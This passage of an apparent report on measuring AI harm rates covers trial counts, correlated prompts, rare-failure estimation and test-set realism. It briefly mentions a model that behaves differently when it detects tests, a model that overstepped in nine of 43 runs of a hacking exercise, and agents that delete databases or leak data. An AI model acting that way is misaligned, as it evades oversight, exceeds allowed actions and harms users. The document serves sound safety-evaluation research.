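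Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. At a harm rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, and at 0.5% between two and three. One failure is fewer than either rate predicts, so it shifts the odds towards the lower rate by about sevenfold, compared with fourteenfold for a clean result. A single failure can therefore support a claim that the behaviour is rare. But if the rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure in 520 prompts weakly favours the higher rate.

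### Where public test sets fall

Kaur applies these formulas to eight public test sets with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful responses on AdvBench, a widely cited collection of 520 harmful requests. That chance would be 73% on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and still 12% on the largest set.

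The range of sizes makes the field's testing look slightly better than it is, because neither the largest set nor the smallest measures how often a model produces harmful output. The largest, a Chinese subset of SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, and the smallest, XSTest, checks whether a model wrongly refuses 250 harmless requests. Kaur includes both because people cite all eight sets in support of the same kind of claim.

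Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more prompts, because both rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. If the developer tests each model on AdvBench's prompts, the chance is 23%. A report that a new model has halved a low rate of harmful answers may therefore rest on a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

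### Related prompts

All of these numbers assume independent trials. The authors of test sets often write a few dozen templates and then produce variants of each, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Ten variants of one request are therefore worth fewer than ten separate requests. With *m* prompts per family and a correlation *r* between results within a family, *n* prompts are worth roughly

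*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

independent ones. The correlation is 0 if the variants behave like unrelated prompts and 1 if they always give the same result.

A set of 520 prompts, made up of 52 families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, has a divisor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The set is therefore equivalent to about 274 independent prompts, fewer than the 299 needed to rule out a harm rate of 1%. With families of 25 and the same correlation, it would be equivalent to 153 independent prompts, and finding no harmful responses would limit the harm rate only to about 2%.

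A developer can't make up the loss by generating more variants either. As each family grows, the effective number of prompts approaches the number of families divided by *r*. Twenty families with a correlation of 0.1 are never equivalent to more than 200 independent prompts, even if a language model writes a million variants of each. The evaluator needs new families, which take more thought to write than paraphrases.

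The formula is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. Both methods show that related prompts make it easier for an unsafe model to pass.

### What counts as one trial

The same problem arises when evaluators ask the same question several times. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic published in 2023. Anthropic used 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each, 1,640 in all. Four prompts produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, the harm rate is between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. The rate that matters to users is the rate per response, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate it because the company did not publish the number of harmful responses.

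When the attacker is human, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes 100 messages, each based on the last reply. Counting the messages separately would make the evidence look up to 100 times stronger than it is. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formulas in their own favour.

Agents make the choice of unit harder still, because evaluators often divide a long dangerous task into steps and start the agent at each step from a prepared position. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what having no successes on the separate steps implies about a long campaign. In one example, an agent fails all ten trials at each of four steps. With so few trials, the agent could still have a success rate of about 9% on every step, at 97.5% confidence.

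Suppose the evaluator wants a chance below 1% that the agent ever completes the whole task. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports that claim for a campaign of up to 169 attempts, counting every try at a single step as an attempt. If the agent keeps its progress when it fails, the record supports the claim for only up to ten. An intruder who has a foothold in a network and can retry a failed command is closer to the second case. The calculation also assumes that the agent does no better in a real campaign than it did from the prepared positions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests do not check this assumption.

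### A million uses a day

If 2,995 trials produce no harmful behaviour, they can establish an upper limit of 0.1% on the harm rate. For a model used a million times a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 1,000 harmful events a day. After 299,572 trials with no harmful behaviour, the limit would be ten a day.

To limit the harm to one event a year, the developer has to show that the rate is below 1 in 365 million. By the rule of three, that takes about 1.1 billion trials without a failure, which is equal to three years of the service's traffic. In general, showing that no more than one failure is expected in *N* uses takes about 3*N* trials without a failure.

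Whether 1.1 billion trials is practical depends on the kind of trial. At an invented price of one cent each, short automated prompts would cost $11 million, which a leading developer could pay. Agent tasks at $10 each would cost $11 billion. If people spent a minute checking each result, the checking would take about 9,000 working years, so a test on this scale needs automated scoring. If the scorer misses half of the harmful outputs, the upper bound on the harm rate doubles. If it always misses one kind of harm, running more trials will not reveal that harm.

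The limit is a worst case, and the true harm rate may be far lower. A developer with 2,995 clean trials cannot use the test alone to rule out close to 1,000 harmful events a day, and it needs other evidence to argue for a lower figure.

### What other industries concluded

Engineers had this argument about aircraft software decades ago. The usual requirement for the most critical systems on a civil airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a test would be expected to run for ten billion hours before producing a single failure. That is about 1.14 million years with one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running in parallel.

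Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten it enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which programmers had removed bugs one by one and measured the failure rate after each repair. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target failure rate after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

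Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, a system that has run for a time *t* without failing has a 50% chance of running for another *t* without failing. An engineer who wants a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first observe a billion failure-free hours. By the same reasoning, a model that has completed 2,995 trials without a failure has about a 0.3% chance of getting through its next million uses without one.

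Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the repaired system for a long time without failure. The same applies to AI, so strictly speaking, a developer that retrains its model after a bad test result has to start counting trials again from zero.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To demonstrate a rate no higher than that, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about 12.5 years. If some deaths did occur, estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Injuries are common enough that a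 few million miles could give a useful answer. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that it may be impossible to judge the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

The comparison with AI is not exact, partly because developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli allow a similar exception for systems that engineers can test much faster than they are used. A system that receives one input a day, but can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.32 years of testing to show that it meets the one-in-a-billion target. Butler and Finelli doubt that the exception often applies, because slow systems usually do more work on each input and someone has to check whether each answer is right. Language models fit the exception when they answer short questions and a program can check the answers,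 but not when they carry out a week-long research project.

By the time Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. They wrote that this made doubts about the test equipment, and about the program that decides whether each output is correct, more important. They also corrected a common misreading of their original paper, which people had cited as setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. They had never proposed a fixed limit, because the limit depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence available.

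### What prior evidence can save

That other evidence is the best reply to the pessimistic calculations. RAND calculated its figure of 275 million miles for an assessor who knows nothing about the car beforehand. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, repeated the calculation for an assessor with a definite but limited prior belief, making the most pessimistic assumption about everything the belief leaves open. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car is 100 times as safe as a human driver needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

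The same method works for the exploit claim. Suppose the developer has designed its safeguards to keep successful attacks below 1 in 100,000 and wants to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If it is 90% confident in the design, it needs about 750 clean attempts instead of 2,995. If it is 10% confident, it needs about 5,200.

The saving is justified only if there are good reasons for the 90%. For cars, Zhao and colleagues have in mind simple backup systems that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A frontier model has no comparably simple part that guarantees good behaviour, although a separate filter or a strict limit on network access might do so for some harms. A good record with earlier models supports a much weaker belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer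 with no other information should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models in a row, the chance that the next one is unsafe is still about 8%, even if it is similar to the others.

Changes between versions can also cancel the reduction in testing. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has completed its 69 million miles and then receives an update. The new version needs no further testing if the assessor is certain that it is at least as safe as the old one. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million. AI developers release new versions every few months, often with new abilities, so they can rarely be certain that nothing has become worse.

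Prior confidence also increases the amount of testing required when failures occur. In another example, with 43 deaths during testing, the standard calculation requires about 5 billion miles and the method of Zhao and colleagues requires 79 billion.

Another option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines for nuclear power barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed greater reliability, its designers had to add separate safety mechanisms. The equivalent for AI would be to accept a modest, testable claim about the model and add independent safeguards to prevent its failures from causing serious harm.

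### Who sets the tolerated rate

All of these calculations need a tolerated harm rate, which testing cannot supply. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that a competent authority should set this rate publicly before testing begins, along with the range of inputs it applies to. They compare the decision to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept for the sake of getting around. They say no major AI framework gives such a number, including the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. The EU's Code of Practice leaves the decision to providers.

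The number of clean trials Kaur's formula requires depends on who decides. A developer loses money from every week of delay, while other people would bear much of the harm from an unsafe release. At a harm rate of 1% and starting from even odds, a developer that considers an unsafe release only twice as bad as a delay needs 138 clean trials. A regulator who considers it 100 times as bad needs 915, so the two could apply the formula correctly and still disagree about whether the model is ready.

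Aviation's impressive safety record supports Levy and Perl's proposal less than it seems to. They cite aviation as proof that complex systems can meet numerical safety thresholds, and they report that nobody has attributed a commercial airliner crash to a failure of software certified under DO-178, the industry's standard. But aviation authorities set the one-in-a-billion target without a way to test software against it. According to Littlewood and Strigini, an early edition of DO-178 gave no numerical requirement for software errors because the available methods could not provide enough confidence. Certification relied on good engineering practice, and the evidence that it worked came from years of flying.

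Levy and Perl's proposal runs into the same limit. They suggest that developers could use Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound on sampling error, to calculate the sample size needed to certify a failure rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence. At that precision, the inequality requires more than two billion billion samples, while the zero-failure formula requires 4.6 billion clean trials. But their main point still holds. A regulator can set the tolerated rate first, and if that rate is too low to test, everyone will at least know that the safety claim depends on something other than tests.

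Aviation offers a good method for choosing an acceptable failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini show that one failure per billion hours amounts to about a 10% chance of a single failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The rate follows from the total harm people will tolerate and the total amount of flying. A regulator could do the same for AI by dividing the tolerated number of harmful events a year by the expected number of uses a year. The acceptable rate would have to fall as the product grew, because a model with ten times as many users causes ten times as much harm at the same rate per use.

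### What developers disclose

Even with an agreed rate, outsiders can check a claim against it only if developers publish how many trials they ran and how many failed. Kaur looked for these counts in nine public documents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the latest from May 2025. Only one harm rate came with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly related the trials were. Kaur describes the review as preliminary, and it predates the longer risk reports of 2026, so current practice may be better.

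Developers could publish the missing numbers with almost no effort, since they need them to calculate their own percentages. Readers could then work out how uncertain a reported rate is. For example, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had overstepped in nine of 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise. If the runs were independent, the true rate in that exercise was probably between 10% and 36%.

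## Estimating rare failures with fewer trials

An evaluator who only counts failures needs about 300,000 trials without one to show that a harm rate is below 1 in 100,000. The number is so large partly because counting records only whether each trial failed. Evaluators can learn more by choosing tests that unsafe models usually fail, by measuring how close each query came to causing harm, or by sampling from a model that fails more often. They can also break a rare failure into steps that are each common enough to count. Each method replaces some trials with assumptions, which the evaluator has to check.

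### Tests that unsafe models usually fail

According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the evidence from a failed attack depends on two rates: *q*<sub>1</sub>, the probability that the attack succeeds against an unsafe model, and *q*<sub>0</sub>, the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If *n* independent runs all fail to produce harm, they provide this much evidence that the model is acceptable:

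*n* × log<sub>2</sub>[(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)] bits

One bit of evidence that a model is acceptable halves the odds that it is unsafe. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It then fails nine times as often against acceptable models as against unsafe ones, so one failed campaign provides log<sub>2</sub> 9 = 3.17 bits. If the odds were even at the start, that result lowers the probability that the model is unsafe to 10%, and a second failed campaign lowers it to about 1%. If an unsafe model responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%, an evaluator using a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 without a harmful response to get the same 3.17 bits.

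These rates are illustrative, and a campaign can require far more resources than a prompt, but the rates show why a high attack success rate proves little by itself. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one failure of the better test. If both rates are 90%, a failure provides no evidence. This could happen if the judge counts vague, useless answers as harmful, because an attack that draws such answers from every model would look very successful.

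To estimate *q*<sub>1</sub>, the evaluator needs a positive control, a model known to have the fault or ability in question. Without one, an attack might have failed only because the attackers lacked skill. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the fault or ability in them.

A small number of control runs leaves the attackers' success rate uncertain. If they beat the control in nine of ten campaigns, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is at least 61%. At 61%, and with *q*<sub>0</sub> still at 10%, a failed campaign provides 1.2 bits instead of 3.17. The control also has to resemble the model under test. A fault that researchers deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and if the model under test can detect tests, its fault may not appear in them even when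 the control's does.

The other rate, *q*<sub>0</sub>, is even harder to measure, because the evaluator needs a model known to be acceptable. Kaur falls back on the highest plausible value of *q*<sub>0</sub>, which gives a cautious estimate of the evidence.

A failed attack campaign is good evidence that skilled attackers cannot easily break the model, but the evaluator still has to estimate separately how many harmful answers the model would give in a million uses.

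### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Two queries that a model refuses on the first try may carry very different risks. If an evaluator sends each one 1,000 times, the first might produce five harmful answers and the second none. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a query's chance of producing the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of queries.

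The method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use, and measure each one's elicitation probability *p*.
2. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries that score at least *ψ*.
4. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, find the score at which *S* = 1/*n*, which is *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert it back to a probability.

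The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the extreme upper end approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which gives a straight line on this scale.

In an invented example with 1,000 queries, the worst query produces harm with probability 10<sup>−3</sup> and the tenth worst, which represents the worst in 100, with probability 10<sup>−5</sup>. The tenfold increase from 100 to 1,000 queries therefore shrinks the size of the exponent from 5 to 3, or multiplies it by 0.6. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.6 again. The worst of 10,000 queries would have an exponent of 1.8, or a probability of 1.6%, and the worst of 100,000 an exponent of 1.08, or about 8%. An attacker who found that last query and sent it 30 times would have a more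 than 90% chance of getting a harmful answer, even though the worst query in the original test produced one only once in 1,000 attempts on average.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computing power, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation instead of repeated sampling.

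The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. For the average to be that high, the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer therefore can't treat a single forecast as a safe upper limit.

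In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, where the researchers varied the instructions to the model instead of the query.

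These models are all old, and the attackers never adapted to the models' replies. The largest forecast covered a set about 1,000 times the size of the test, but a developer who runs 1,000 test queries on a model that will be used a billion times would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out when the forecasts underestimate the risk. With the usual ten scores, the method tends to overestimate it, which is the safer mistake. But it can badly underestimate the risk if the test misses a rare and especially dangerous kind of query. In one of their experiments, such queries made up 0.15% of the total. A test of 100 queries misses all of them 86% of the time, but a deployment of 2,000 contains about three. In an example with a language model that had to keep a password secret, the method predicted that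 the worst prompt would extract the password about 35% of the time, but the true figure was about 93%.

Schwarzer and Niekum also trained small models to fail more predictably, which greatly reduced forecast errors. They had to block changes that increased the risk, because the simplest version of the training often made a model more predictable by making it less safe.

### Sampling from a less safe model

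Measuring a query's elicitation probability by repeated sampling is expensive when the probability is low. Importance sampling reduces the cost by taking answers from a less safe version of the model, where harmful ones are common, and then correcting for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use this estimator:

estimated harm rate = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) × *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) / *q*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)

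Here *k* is the number of answers sampled from the less safe model, and *h* is 1 if a judge considers an answer harmful and 0 if not. The weight *p*/*q* is the probability that the original model gives that exact answer, divided by the probability that the less safe model does.

For example, suppose there is only one possible harmful answer, which the original model gives once in 10,000 attempts and the less safe model once in ten. Among 1,000 answers from the less safe model, about 100 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.001. The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling 1,000 answers from the original model would probably produce no harmful answers.

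Angell and colleagues make the less safe model by steering. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the average difference to that activity while the model generates an answer. Steering too strongly makes the answers so different from the original model's that the weights are unreliable. They therefore mix in some of the original model's probabilities, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens (words or pieces of words), and use a pilot sample to choose the best combination.

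The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Angell and colleagues also showed how many failures a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, they first took only the model's most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers.

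| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may be due to mistakes by the judge, which is also an AI model. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm. The Olmo result suggests a lower rate, at most about 1 in 50,000 for that model if false alarms were spread evenly over requests. So the judge's mistakes probably do not explain most of the rise for Llama-3.1-8B, unless they are much more common on that model's answers.

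The chance of a harmful answer also depends heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million, but it was 19% for one paraphrase of that request. Even a precise estimate for one wording can therefore be very different from the risk when the same request is worded another way.

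The researchers used their estimates to forecast the worst risk among unseen queries, as Jones and colleagues had done, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the paraphrases at random, so the "unseen" queries included new wordings of requests already in the test. Forecasting the risk of new requests would be harder.

### When the less safe model fails differently

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong answer if the less safe model rarely produces the failures that matter. A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026) gives an example. A model calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million conversations and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while its less safe version often says "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". An evaluator who samples from the less safe version would put the rate of insults at about 1 in a million,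 which is 11 times too low.

Pernice and Aranguri blend the token probabilities of the original model and a less safe version in various proportions, measure how often the blends fail, and extend the trend back to the original. On Qwen 3 4B, this worked as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs, and better than importance sampling. But they scored each method on how well it separated prompts that produced harm at least once in 100,000 runs from prompts that never did, so a method could score well and still get the actual rates wrong.

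Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested the rates directly. Their method, ALE, starts with a model before and after safety training and calculates how the training changed the probability of each token. It then reverses the change, going past the untrained model until failures are common. The setting *α* is −1 for the safety-trained model, 0 for the untrained one, and positive for models less safe than either. If the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line, the rate at any setting *β* is

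*P*(*β*) = *P*(*α*) × exp[*s*(*β* − *α*)]

where *s* is the slope of the line. ALE estimates *P*(*α*) and *s* from a single batch of answers, since the token probabilities of the failures reveal how quickly the rate is changing.

In the main example, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through its running time. At *α* = 4.5, the amplified model failed in 124 of 1,024 runs, or 12%. With an invented slope of 1.7, the rate for the safety-trained model would be 0.12 × exp(−1.7 × 5.5), or about 1 in 100,000. Because the extrapolation covers such a distance, a slope just 10% lower would make the estimate about 2.5 times higher.

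ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts in 37 of 41 cases. Each batch used about 1,000 labelled runs, plus some cheaper unlabelled runs to choose the setting. Measuring the lowest rates directly can take hundreds of thousands of runs.

The direct counts also show how importance sampling goes wrong. In one of the harder coding tasks, the safety-trained model failed about once in 8,000 runs, but none of its failing programs appeared in the amplified batch. Two importance-sampling estimates were more than 60 times too low, while ALE was only 31% too high. In the same group of 12 harder cases, however, one ALE estimate was about eight times too low and another was five times too high. Importance sampling did better when the amplified model produced nearly all of the same failures, but the researchers could check this overlap only after making the direct counts that these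 methods are supposed to replace.

A developer can still use the estimates if it leaves a margin for error. With errors of this size, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 would reasonably support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but an estimate of 1 in 2,000 would not. Outside evaluators often won't be able to repeat the calculation, because importance sampling and ALE require the token probabilities of both models, and companies rarely give outsiders that much access.

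### Splitting a rare failure into steps

A failure too rare to observe directly may be the last of several events that are each fairly common. If *F*<sub>1</sub>, *F*<sub>2</sub> and so on are increasingly dangerous situations, each contained in the one before, then

*P*(failure) = *P*(*F*<sub>1</sub>) × *P*(*F*<sub>2</sub> given *F*<sub>1</sub>) × … × *P*(failure given the last situation)

Five steps with a probability of 10% each give a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate that 20,000 samples per step, or 100,000 in total, would be enough to estimate this rate. Direct sampling would take about 10 million samples for an estimate with a 10% error.

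Engineers have used this approach for decades to estimate the risk of structural failure, where they can measure how close a beam is to breaking. Jailbreaks have no obvious equivalent measure, so SCARCE uses known examples of safe and harmful behaviour to learn a score for how close a case is to failure. It keeps roughly the top tenth of cases, generates new ones that score at least as high, and repeats until it reaches the threshold for failure. Multiplying the shares of cases that passed each step gives the estimated probability of failure.

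For jailbreaks, a high score is only a stand-in for real harm, so the method also needs a correction from labelled examples:

*P*(jailbreak) = *P*(high score) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are real jailbreaks, and recall is the share of real jailbreaks that get a high score.

Wang and colleagues first tested SCARCE on an image classifier that misread slightly altered handwritten digits about 0.4% of the time. SCARCE's estimates were almost exactly right, while those of a traditional splitting method were more than double the true rate. The team then tested SCARCE on jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B and reported an average error of 2.6%. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the result shows good agreement but does not establish 2.6% accuracy.

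The jailbreak test also does not show that SCARCE can save trials when each attack has only a tiny chance of success, because the attacks in the test succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues got a rare event by assuming that, for example, only one user in 1,000 was an attacker and multiplying the success rate by 0.001. An evaluator could multiply the success rate from an ordinary test in the same way, and about 900 attacks are enough to estimate a 10% success rate with a 10% relative error.

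SCARCE has a mathematical guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the estimate from the steps is no more than 20 times the true probability. This protects a developer from greatly exaggerating the risk. But to judge a safety claim, a regulator would need to know how far the estimate could fall below the true risk, and the guarantee sets no limit on that.

The main danger for any splitting method is a failure with no warning signs. If a model can go straight from an ordinary, low-scoring answer to a harmful one, the evaluator may discard the cases that would have led to harm.

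### Long agent tasks

These savings would matter most for agents, because a single run can take hours and cost many dollars. Most of the methods have so far been tried only on short outputs. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) cite agents that delete databases or leak data as their motivation, but they tested their method on GPT-2 and a small Gemma model, with outputs of at most 50 tokens.

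The researchers repeatedly retrained the less safe model to make the event more common while keeping the importance weights stable. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. But the events were appearances of particular tokens, chosen because the researchers could calculate their true probabilities. For comparison, they also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which explores by making local changes to outputs. It found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

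Importance sampling gets harder as outputs get longer because an answer's weight is the product of one probability ratio per token. Suppose the two models' probabilities typically differ by 10% per token, in random directions. The weights then vary by a factor of two over 50 tokens, but by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 tokens, which an agent can easily produce. At that length, a few runs dominate the estimate.

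Pernice and Aranguri suggest that their method could work on entire multi-turn evaluations, since it needs only a pass-or-fail result at the end. They have not tested this. Angell and colleagues give a formula for multi-turn conversations but leave the experiments to future work.

Splitting may suit agents better, because an evaluator could save an agent's progress and restart from the most dangerous points instead of starting every run from the beginning. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do something similar with text. They sample only from the original model and use its internal activity to decide which partial answers get more computation. With an agent, the evaluator would also have to save and copy its environment, including files, accounts and any other people or programs involved.

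Extrapolating from the worst queries would be expensive because each query must be run many times. At a hypothetical $10 per run, measuring 1,000 tasks 100 times each would cost $1 million. For now, a small number of discriminating tests with a good positive control is probably the most practical choice for long tasks, because each run can provide a lot of evidence.

### Wrong queries and wrong labels

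Each of these methods can precisely estimate the wrong failure rate if the test queries do not resemble real use. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. In the SCARCE experiments, Wang and colleagues calibrated the method for one style of attack and then applied it to another, and the error rose to about 42%. Recalibrating with labelled examples of the new style brought the error back down to 2.9%, but a developer has no such examples for an attack that nobody has invented yet.

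Labelling errors also matter more as harm gets rarer. If a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000, a true harm rate of 1 in 100,000 will look about 100 times higher.

Importance sampling can make such an error worse. In the earlier example with 1,000 samples, each truly harmful answer had a weight of 0.001. A refusal has a weight slightly above 1, because the original model refuses more often than the less safe one. If the judge mistakenly flags a single refusal as harmful, the estimate rises by about 0.0011, which is 11 times the true harm rate. Evaluators should therefore check the flagged answers with the highest weights by hand.

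Amplification does not help with a kind of harm that the judge always misses, such as working code with a subtle backdoor, because the judge misses the extra examples too. The evaluator would also need a positive control for the judge, made up of harmful answers of that kind mixed with harmless ones.

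## Which situations the tests must include

Trial counts and rare-failure estimates support a safety claim only if the test cases resemble the situations the claim covers. If they don't, running more tests does not help. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues this by supposing that evaluators draw test cases from a distribution *Q* while real use follows a distribution *P*. A run of clean trials limits the harm rate under *Q*, but the model might cause harm only in a set of situations that almost never comes up in the tests and makes up nearly all of real use. The tests would then be clean even though the product would almost always be harmful. The test results cannot rule out such a set, so on their own they put no upper limit on the harm rate under *P*.

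Real cases are less extreme. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 10% of conversations longer than 50 messages and never in shorter ones, and 2% of real conversations are that long. The model then gives harmful help in 0.2% of all real conversations. An evaluator who sends only single prompts will find no harm even in 3 million trials, which would normally be enough to conclude that the rate is at most about one in a million.

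To infer the harm rate in real use from the tests, the evaluator needs an assumption that links the two. A simple one is that no kind of situation is more than *c* times as common in use as in the tests. The harm rate in use is then at most *c* times the rate in the tests. If *c* is 10, 2,995 clean trials support a limit of 1% on the harm rate in use instead of 0.1%, and the evaluator needs ten times as many clean trials to bring the limit back to 0.1%. In the example with long conversations, no value of *c* is large enough, because the tests include no long conversations.

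### How far public test sets are from real use

Kaur compared two public test sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a record of real chatbot conversations. One similarity score measured the words that prompts share, and another compared their meaning as represented by a neural network. Prompts from the two test sets scored 0.18 and 0.19 when compared with each other, but only 0.057 and 0.055 when compared with the user queries. On two other measures, which compare whole collections, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the user queries. Good results on one test set may therefore be weak evidence of how a model would perform even on the other.

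Claims about catastrophic misuse concern the small share of traffic that comes from people trying to cause harm, so a test set can differ greatly from everyday questions and still be good if it closely resembles real attacks. Outsiders cannot check whether it does without a large public collection of real attack traffic. Kaur knows of none, and thinks building one should take priority over enlarging the existing test sets. Developers have their own logs, but can identify in them only the attacks that somebody recognised.

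Even if the tests include every important kind of situation, the result depends on the proportion of each kind. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the true figure is 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by how common each animal is there.

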